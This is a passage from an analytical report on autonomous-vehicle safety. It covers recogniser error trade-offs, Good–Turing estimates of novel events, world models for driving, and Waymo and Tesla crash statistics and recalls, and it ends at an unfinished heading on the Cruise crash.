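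A recogniser can help even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 20% of the bag-like objects on the road are solid, and the recogniser correctly identifies 95% of real bags but mistakes 5% of solid objects for bags. Out of 1,000 bag-like objects, it will label 760 real bags and 10 solid objects as bags. An object labelled as a bag therefore has a 10/770, or 1.3%, chance of being solid, so the car should drive on.

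Without a recogniser, the car would brake for all 1,000 objects, 800 of them needlessly, for a total penalty of 1,600 units. With one, it would brake needlessly for 40 bags and hit 10 solid objects, for a penalty of 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 units. If the recogniser mistook 10% of solid objects for bags, the car would hit 20 of them and the penalty would be 2,080 units, which is worse than braking for everything. In this example, the recogniser helps only if it mistakes fewer than about 7.6% of solid objects for bags.

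The threshold also depends on the traffic. With a lorry close behind, needless hard braking might do 20 units of harm, so the car should brake hard only if the chance of a solid object is above 20/120, or 17%. If the car notices the object early, it can slow down gently, which does perhaps 0.2 units of harm. That is worth doing if the chance of a solid object is above 0.2%, and it gives the car more time to look. A car that sees farther therefore has less need to know what the object is.

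### How often something new turns up

A company can estimate how often its cars will meet new kinds of event from the events it has already logged. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula

P₀ = N₁ / n

P₀ is the chance that the next event is of a kind not yet in the log, N₁ is the number of kinds logged exactly once, and n is the total number of logged events.

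This works because each logged event can be treated as if it came after all the others. It would have been new if it was the only one of its kind, so the share of single sightings should be about the chance that the next event is new.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 800 of them are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is 800/10,000, or 8%. If a car meets one unusual event every 1,000 miles, it meets a new kind about every 1,000/0.08 = 12,500 miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet about 320 new kinds a week at that rate. The rate of new kinds should fall as the log grows.

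A single earlier sighting may not be enough to train a network, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate how often a system will meet conditions for which it has too few examples. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event is of a kind seen exactly once is 2N₂ / n, where N₂ is the number of kinds logged twice. If the log contains 300 such kinds, the chance is 6%. Adding the 8% for new kinds gives a 14% chance that the next unusual event is of a kind the fleet has seen at most once.

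The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If every colour of mattress is a separate kind, almost everything is new. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting a winter in Boston. The log omits anything the car fails to detect, such as a cable it drives past. If many of the missed events are of new kinds, the estimate comes out too low.

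### Whether fixing known cases is enough

If new kinds of surprise keep appearing, fixing each one after a car has met it may never make the fleet safe. Koopman called this the heavy-tail ceiling in the post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and illustrated it with two imaginary fleets. Each fleet drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

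| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Both fleets meet about 1,000 surprises during testing. Fleet A can fix almost everything. Fleet B can fix about 1,000 kinds, but this removes only about 1% of its risk. It would have to drive 100 billion miles to meet each kind once on average, which would take about 480 years at four million miles a week.

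A company could use Good–Turing estimation to tell whether its fleet is more like Fleet A or Fleet B, by checking how quickly the share of surprises seen only once falls as its log grows. Fleet A would have almost no such surprises after a billion miles, while they would make up about 99% of Fleet B's. Real fleets probably lie somewhere in between.

Koopman now thinks the industry probably won't solve this training problem in the foreseeable future. One reason is that familiar things can combine in a practically unlimited number of ways. Another is that retraining may not remove a fault that engineers have found, which Koopman suspects is partly due to end-to-end networks. But Koopman says a company does not have to catch every unusual case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

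### One response for many surprises

The best reply to the heavy-tail argument is that many new kinds of event call for the same response. A mattress, a sofa, a ladder and a fridge are different kinds of object, but the car should slow down and keep clear of all of them. Li and colleagues similarly say that detecting an obstacle is more important than working out its category. The car in the earlier example meets a new kind of event every 12,500 miles. If 95% of new kinds called for slowing down and keeping clear, it would meet one that needed a different response every 250,000 miles.

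Engineers also do not need a separate fix for each kind of object. Detecting solid objects from farther away helps with all of them, including kinds that no car has encountered, whereas fixing the response to sofas helps only with sofas.

The reply does not refute Koopman's argument, though, because the argument concerns unsafe surprises, and a sofa that the car already responds to safely is not one. A good general response therefore reduces the number of unsafe surprises, but the remaining ones can still have a heavy tail. If it handled 95% of Fleet B's surprises, the fleet would encounter an unsafe one every 20 million miles instead of every million. Another billion miles of testing would still reveal only 1% of the remaining kinds.

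The reply fails completely when the car does not detect that anything is wrong. The car may mistake floodwater for road, miss a cable or confidently classify a strange object as harmless, and then nothing prompts it to slow down or ask a person for help. Koopman considers recognizing when a car needs help a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

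It also fails when the response comes too late. A car that reacts only to things in its path will not slow down for a ball that is about to leave the lane, and may be unable to stop when a child runs after it. Slowing for everything that might matter would prevent this, but the car would brake so often that it would hold up traffic and risk being hit from behind.

Stopping is sometimes the wrong thing to do. A car that stops on a level crossing to avoid a box on the far side may be hit by a train. A map can mark the crossing, but it can't show where a flood is rising or which way a fire is spreading.

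## Whether world models supply the missing understanding

To deal with a rising flood or a spreading fire, a car has to predict what will happen next. World models are trained to make such predictions, and developers use them in three ways. They can use a world model as a simulator to train or test a driving network. They can also add prediction as an extra training task, so that the driving network learns to anticipate. Or the car can run a world model while driving to compare the likely results of different actions.

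### One cut-in

In its basic form, a world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action:

s(t+1) ~ p( s(t+1) | s(t), a(t) )

Here s is the state of the scene, which may be camera images, an occupancy grid or a list of learned numbers, and a is the car's action. The model assigns probabilities to a range of possible next states, because other drivers are only partly predictable. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast.

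Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second. A silver car in the next lane, 15 metres ahead and travelling at 15 metres per second, has begun to drift towards the line between them. The model predicts that the silver car will cut in within a second and then hold its speed.

| Time | Gap if the car keeps its speed | Gap if it brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 m | 15 m |
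| 1 second | 10 m | 11 m |
| 2 seconds | 5 m | 9 m |
| 3 seconds | 0 m (collision) | 9 m |

Simple arithmetic gives the gaps. The model has to learn the hard part, which is to recognise from a slight drift that the silver car is about to cut in, and to predict how its driver would respond if the driverless car sped up instead.

With a simulator, engineers can make the silver car cut in hundreds of times at different distances and test how the driving network responds. If the network is trained on prediction, it has to work out from recordings where the silver car will be two seconds later, which encourages it to detect the drift. A car that uses a world model while driving would compare the two columns itself and brake. This last use dates back to at least 2016, when *Learning a Driving Simulator* (Santana and Hotz) described comma.ai's approach as planning manoeuvres by simulating future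 events on the road.

### Simulated elephants

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates both camera images and lidar readings. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a huge variety of videos. With further training, the model learned to produce lidar readings that match its images. Waymo says most of the industry's simulation models learn only from a company's own road recordings, whereas this one can create scenes Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as those with an elephant, a tornado or a car-sized tumbleweed.

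Engineers can control the simulator by describing a scene in words, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or changing how the Waymo car drives. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight of a car's cameras. Elluswamy describes it as the driving network with its inputs and outputs swapped, since it takes the previous state and the current action and produces the next state. Both networks can therefore learn from the same recordings. In one demonstration, Tesla replayed a night scene in which an earlier version of the software had passed too close to a person walking a dog and the driver had intervened. The newer software left more room. In another, engineers altered an uneventful motorway recording so that a car on the right cut in.

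Wayve announced its first world model for driving, GAIA-1, in 2023. It generated driving video from video, text and actions (Wayve, 2023). The latest version, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters and is meant mainly for testing, as James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick to find out whether such models are reliable enough for formal safety assessments.

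### Practising in a learned world

A network that only imitates recordings gets little practice at recovering from its own small errors. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, tested whether practice in a learned simulator helps. They trained a world model with 500 million parameters on 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving, and used it like this:

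1. The simulation starts from two seconds of a real recording.
2. The driving network chooses an action, and a separate model of the vehicle works out the car's new position, allowing for effects such as wind and delayed steering.
3. The world model generates the image the camera would record from that position.
4. The world model also has access to one second of the real recording from later in the drive. It uses this to work out how a person would get the car from its present position to where the human driver ended up, and the driving network learns to copy that.

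The researchers compared this method with plain imitation and with a simpler simulator that shifts the pixels of a real image to a new viewpoint. They tested all three networks in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that none of them had trained in.

| Test | Plain imitation | Shifted images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
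| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Plain imitation drove worst even though it matched the recordings best, which is strong evidence that practice matters. But the simpler simulator worked just as well as the world model, so the benefit came from practising rather than from deeper knowledge of the world. The tests also covered only basic steering. Goff and colleagues expect the world model to outperform the simpler simulator with more data, because the simpler simulator's shifted images break down when the car moves more than about four metres from its recorded path, and they cannot show other drivers reacting.

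The researchers also gave the networks to 500 users of comma.ai's driver-assistance software for about two months. The network trained in the world model was engaged for 52% of the distance driven, compared with 48% for the one trained on shifted images. This shows that training in a world model carries over to real roads, but people supervised the driving and a conventional system controlled the speed.

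### Learning to anticipate

A driving network can also benefit from learning to predict even if it makes no predictions while driving. In *TrajWAM*, Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to plan a path and, as an extra task, to predict features of a bird's-eye view of the scene up to two seconds ahead, then switched off the prediction branch for driving.

They tested four versions on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 simulated routes. The driving score, out of 100, measures how much of each route the car completes, with deductions for infractions.

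| Extra training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 86.22 | 157 |
| Predict the future without being told the car's path | 85.34 | 161 |
| Predict the future given the car's path | 89.34 | 164 |
| Also make predictions differ when the path differs | 91.53 | 166 |

Predicting the future raised the driving score only when the network had to link that future to the car's own movement. When the researchers deliberately paired scenes with the wrong paths, much of the gain disappeared. This is good evidence that learning the consequences of actions improves driving, at least in simulation.

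The improvement was uneven, though. The network passed only 65% of the emergency-braking tests, compared with 78% for DeepSight, an earlier system with a similar design. Even on a powerful graphics card, it took about 3.5 seconds to generate its reasoning and a path. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels more than 50 metres in that time.

### Comparing futures on the road

A world model is only useful to consult while driving if it can predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones. This is difficult because recorded driving is mostly safe. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier models tended to predict safe outcomes whatever the car did. Given a command to steer off the road, such a model might still show the car driving on normally.

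To fix this, they added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA, some of them from a simulated car whose steering and speed were random. These made up only about 2% of the training clips, but they helped the model follow both good and bad actions in realistic scenes. A second network, also trained in CARLA, scored each predicted video, with penalties for collisions and for driving too slowly.

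Yang and colleagues then used the model to choose between two planners. They picked 300 difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which one planner succeeded and the other failed. NAVSIM gives a score out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort.

| How the path was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Always use the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always use the second planner | 47.2 |
| Use Vista, an earlier world model | 59.2 |
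| Average the two paths | 66.8 |
| Use ReSim without the simulated clips | 69.7 |
| Use ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always pick the better path | 94.2 |

ReSim achieved a little over half of the possible improvement. Averaging the two paths achieved about 40% and beat the world model Vista, so a poor world model can be worse than a crude rule. ReSim generates video by repeatedly removing noise, which its developers acknowledge is currently too inefficient.

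Newer systems are much faster because they predict a compact summary of the scene instead of video. FastWorld, described by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, narrows down a set of possible paths, predicts a short-term future for each remaining path, and uses those predictions to adjust the paths' scores. It can plan 132 times a second on a desktop graphics card and scored 92.2 on the full NAVSIM test, where human drivers score 94.8. Jia and colleagues also found that several planners had often generated a better path than the one they chose, so better predictions could help them choose.

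It is less clear how much the predictions themselves contribute. In *DriveWLA* (2026), a planner with access to predicted futures scored 90.8 on NAVSIM, while an otherwise similar one trained without them scored 89.8. NAVSIM is also a limited test of prediction, because the car commits to one path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score therefore doesn't reward predicting how others would react.

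Closed-loop tests are more informative, but the gains there are small or hard to attribute. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) used predicted futures to score possible paths and succeeded on 69 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, three more than an older network called TCP. A much stronger system, *OccWAM* (2026), models the car's path together with a future occupancy grid. It succeeded on 77% of the routes, compared with 69% for the best earlier system with a world model. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much better predictions helped. The clearest closed-loop gain is still TrajWAM's, which came from prediction during training.

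### Common sense without words

Yann LeCun argues in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that a machine gets common sense from learning to predict the world, not from language. *ReSim* cites the paper for the idea that a world model is a kind of common sense. LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because years of watching and acting have already taught them how objects move, and little of that knowledge is written down.

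LeCun also thinks that predicting every pixel is a mistake. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a roadside tree will move, and a driver doesn't need to. He proposes having the model predict an abstract representation that keeps what matters, such as the silver car's position, and drops the rest. This makes sense for a car choosing what to do, but a simulator for a camera-based driving network still has to generate images, because the network takes images as input.

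Some evidence suggests that the approach works. DINO-WM, which LeCun co-wrote, predicts abstract image features and plans by searching for actions that should lead to a goal image. In driving, *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) fed similar abstract predictions to a planner and scored 89.9 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.1 for the original planner. *ForeDrive* also changed other parts, so prediction may account for only some of the gain.

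*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested DINO-WM and a related model, JEPA-WM, by carrying out the action sequences they had scored. The scores were better than chance overall, but the top-rated sequence often failed when another would have worked. In a maze task, planning succeeded 91% of the time, yet the top-rated sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. Planning succeeded partly because the system kept looking again and replanning. A car can also replan, but it may not be able to recover from a bad first move.

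Searching through more options can make this worse, because a planner that picks whatever looks best will tend to pick paths the model has misjudged. Suppose a model wrongly rates 5% of dangerous paths as safe, and its errors are independent. If it considers 10 dangerous paths, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 paths, it is about 64%.

The rival view is that language models already have the knowledge a car needs. They were trained on a great deal of text about frightened horses, live cables and hand signals, and the newest ones can drive a little. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four general-purpose models controlled the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla using camera images. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. None of the others got halfway, and most stopped at the first corner. Their weaknesses included judging space and acting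 in time, both of which a world model should help with.

Each side is probably right about different scenes. A model could learn from video alone that a huge tumbleweed bounces and that horses bolt. It could perhaps also learn that drivers wait until a road worker turns the stop sign around. But a car needs language to understand a handwritten notice saying that a bridge is closed. The Waymo World Model already draws on both kinds of knowledge, since engineers can describe a scene in words and the model generates it using what it has learned from video.

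### Where simulated worlds mislead

Realistic video can still get the physics wrong. Suppose a simulated car can brake at 9 metres per second squared on a wet road, but a real car can brake at only 7. From 15 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 12.5 metres and the real one in 16.1. A driving network could stop three metres short of an obstacle in every simulated test and still hit it on the real road.

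Errors of this kind occur. When Goff and colleagues told their world model to move the car half a metre sideways, the images showed a smaller shift. Long simulations are harder because each error carries over into the next prediction. Google DeepMind released a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes its physics as more advanced. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). Simulated lidar readings for a scene that no Waymo car has encountered are also hard to check, because there are no real readings to compare them with.

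A world model can also leave out the danger when it replays a real incident. Suppose a red car pulled out of a side street, and engineers want to know what would have happened if the driverless car had been going faster. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that a model usually receives only the start of the recording and the driverless car's new path. Nothing in the start shows that the red car is coming, so the model may generate a believable video without it, and the driving software then passes the test without having to react to the red car.

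Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with two world models in CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and record what actually followed. They recovered much of the missing information by copying what the original camera had recorded into the new view and having the model fill in only the rest. Companies that replay old failures, as Tesla does, need a safeguard like this. But the method works only for about a second, because after that other drivers would have had time to react.

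A simulator also tests only the events that a person or program specifies. An engineer has to ask for the elephant, so the heavy tail that Koopman describes is a problem in simulation too. A language model could suggest scenes much faster than people can, but its suggestions would lean towards the kinds of event people write about.

The real problem in San Francisco's power cut was a backlog of requests for help from driverless cars, which a test could easily have missed. Simulating one car at a dark traffic light would have found little wrong. A simulation would have had to include the whole fleet and the people answering the requests to reveal the backlog.

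### Prediction and reasoning

Whether a world model counts as general-purpose reasoning depends on where its knowledge comes from and how the car uses it. A model trained only on driving recordings doesn't qualify, no matter how well it predicts. Its success would support Tesla's position that driving data is enough.

The Waymo World Model has broad knowledge, but it is a simulator and doesn't run on the car. A driving network trained with simulated elephants may learn to keep its distance from elephants, and perhaps from large animals in general. This training is closer to broad pretraining than to reasoning, because the car doesn't infer anything new when it encounters the animal.

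A car comes closest to reasoning when, while driving, it uses a broadly trained model to predict the results of several actions in an unfamiliar scene and then chooses between them. ReSim does most of this, since it builds on a general video generator and uses its predictions to choose a path. If such a system slowed down for a llama because it predicted that the animal would bolt, it would be reasoning in a useful sense, even without words. But ReSim's hard scenes were ones where two ordinary planners disagreed, and they may not have required any knowledge from outside driving.

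Even a perfect predictor would need a separate way to determine which outcomes are acceptable. LeCun's design has a separate part for this, and ReSim has its scoring network. At a junction where a police officer is holding back traffic, a world model might correctly predict that the car could drive through without hitting anyone, but the system would still need some other means of determining that the car should wait.

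## What the safety record of driverless fleets shows

Driverless fleets have driven far enough to test some of these arguments on real roads. Crash rates measure a fleet's overall safety, and recalls and official investigations reveal the mistakes its cars make. So far only Waymo has driven enough miles to give a reliable crash rate.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares how many crashes these cars had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures include crashes that other people caused.

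| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of just over 1,000. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

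The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. Seven of their crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a drop of only 48%. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because careful driving can only partly prevent a car from being hit from behind.

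Waymo's safety advantage has persisted as its fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark for injury crashes in three steps:

1. They count the passenger vehicles involved in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there.
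2. They correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The first step counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because Waymo's figures count its own cars. Comparing those figures with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is. For example, if two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100.

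The third step can change the result a lot. Suppose drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and one in the suburbs. People who drive a tenth of their miles in the centre will average 1.3, but a fleet that drives half its miles there would average 2.5 at the same local rates.

Waymo's cars clearly have fewer injury crashes than the average driver, but how many fewer depends partly on the method. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the city accounts for more than half of the crashes the benchmark predicts but only 30% of the miles. Leaving out San Francisco lowers Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 73%. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes as well lowers it to about 60%.

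Critics can also object that the average driver is easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that across 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to make a similar comparison with sober drivers.

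The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure does not measure how the cars perform on freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst problems.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. They kept the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation on. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of these to the police.

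Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five.

The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

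Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction, probably mainly because they compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area. Those drivers had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9, still far below the human rate of 6.71 that Waymo used as its benchmark. Waymo drives a lot in dense areas where crashes are common, so Teoh and colleagues' figure probably understates its advantage. Waymo's figure could overstate it if its benchmark gives those areas too much weight.

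Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. A car that often braked for harmless objects would probably be hit from behind more often, so needless braking does not seem to be a big problem for Waymo. But the 40% reduction is based on only 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

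About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars reduce the number of injuries even if the driving is no better, but they do not explain the lower overall crash rate.

None of these studies can show which parts of Waymo's system account for its good safety record. Its sensors, maps, path checks and remote help may all contribute, and so may the absence of drunk driving.

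### Tesla's miles and crashes

Tesla has published much less. Compton reported that in July 2026 Tesla's AI chief said the cars had driven a little over 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". The total had reached one million by early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and nearly two million by the end of that month, according to Motorhead.

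On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear how many of those miles the cars drove without a human monitor on board. The total probably includes a lot of monitored driving, because otherwise the cars would have had to cover about four million miles a month in October and November, after roughly one million in September.

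Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in the reports Tesla filed with NHTSA through September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. That is one crash every 83,000 miles across two million miles of driving. Because the count is small, chance could have moved it well above or below the long-run average. The 95% range for that average is about 15 to 36 crashes over the same distance, or one every 56,000 to 130,000 miles. This range doesn't account for mistakes in Motorhead's count or in the mileage.

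Motorhead describes the crashes in August and September as a surge, but the fleet was also driving much more. By these figures, the cars had 18 crashes in their first million miles and six in the next nearly one million. That suggests improvement, although late reports could still add to September's total.

Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" depends on what counts as notable, since Motorhead's count includes six crashes by the end of June. Some may have been trivial. In one of the crashes Tesla reported in May, the remote operator drove into a tree stump at 2 mph.

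Tesla's rate of one crash every 83,000 miles isn't comparable to Waymo's rate of one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, because Tesla's count includes minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused, whereas Waymo's injury rate leaves out every crash without a reported injury. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity in about 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles, in the data that Teoh and colleagues used. According to Waymo, 41% of the crashes it reports change neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph.

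Comparing the raw counts is fairer. Tesla had about 12 crashes per million miles, with a range of 8 to 18, and Waymo had 7.4. But Teoh and colleagues had already removed many incidents from Waymo's total, which lowers its rate, and NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents in June 2025, which lowers Tesla's. Tesla's cars may well crash more often than Waymo's, but these figures are too rough to show how much more often.

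Injury crashes would make the best comparison, but Tesla has had too few for one. Motorhead mentions one injury crash in the driverless period, which put someone in hospital. One crash in two million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 360,000 miles to one in many millions, a range that includes Waymo's rate.

The crash record of Tesla's Cybercab through the end of September is too short to judge the car's safety. The Cybercab entered service early that month, when it made up 45 of Tesla's 420 registered autonomous vehicles in Texas, according to TechRadar.

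### Three kinds of failure

A crash rate gives no reasons. For the dispute over sensors and understanding, it helps to sort failures by where they began:

- Not seen: the sensors did not register what the car needed to know.
- Seen but misunderstood: the sensors registered it, but the software drew the wrong conclusion.
- Understood but badly handled: the software recognised the situation and chose the wrong response.

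Recall filings are the best public source on why driverless cars fail. Waymo left the cause field blank in three of them, but its descriptions of the defects usually suggest a category of cause.

| Failure | Date | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | October 2023 | Misunderstood |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | Autumn 2025 | Misunderstood, then badly handled |
| Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica | January 2026 | Under investigation |
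| Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs | April 2026 | Probably misunderstood |
| Waymo car drives into floodwater | April 2026 | Understood but badly handled |
| Waymo cars drive between cones into closed lanes | May 2026 | Misunderstood, badly handled or both |
| Waymo car loses sight of a police officer | Recall in November 2026 | Not seen for a moment, then badly handled |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | October and November 2026 | Waymo's announcement gives no cause |

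### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began months before California intervened. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cases in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The cars "did not recognize" the signs. Cameras can normally capture a sign clearly, so the software probably failed to interpret what they recorded, although the filing does not rule out a poor view.

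On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second fault might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave the cars better information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

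The problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway rides across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

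There were no injuries or collisions. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep going. This description doesn't explain why the cars did so. It is reasonable to suspect the same faults as in May, but the November cases could have a different cause.

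These incidents are consistent with Waymo's low injury rate. The rate covers surface streets and would not include a car that drove past a road crew without hitting anyone, so a fleet can have very few injury crashes and still pose a serious risk in one kind of place.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

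The car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, so more sensors would not have helped. Its rule against blocking a bus then overrode a more important rule against passing a bus that is letting children off. To remedy this, Waymo changed which rule took priority. An update meant to improve prediction had made the cars worse at something they previously did properly.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but reports of its cars passing buses continued. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after it, but this is weaker evidence against the fix because the fault had existed for only about two months beforehand and the cars have since driven for a year. The later violations do show that the fix did not end the problem. At least one had a different cause: a remote assistant had given the car incorrect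 information.

### Floodwater and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in anyway. This is the clearest case in which the software recognized a hazard but responded badly. The car needed a rule to stop when the water might be too deep, or a better way to judge the depth.

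As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not improve how they respond to water.

The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. A vehicle that hides an officer from a camera will usually hide them from lidar too, and radar is too coarse to read a hand signal. A human driver would remember the officer and wait, so the car mainly needed to keep using what it had already detected.

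A federal crash report, available as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977*, describes a similar collision in Austin in May. A Waymo stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then drove in and collided with a passenger car. It is unclear whether this was the collision that led to the recall. Waiting for a gap is sensible at an ordinary stop sign, but when an officer is directing traffic, a gap does not mean it is the car's turn.

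### The Cruise crash

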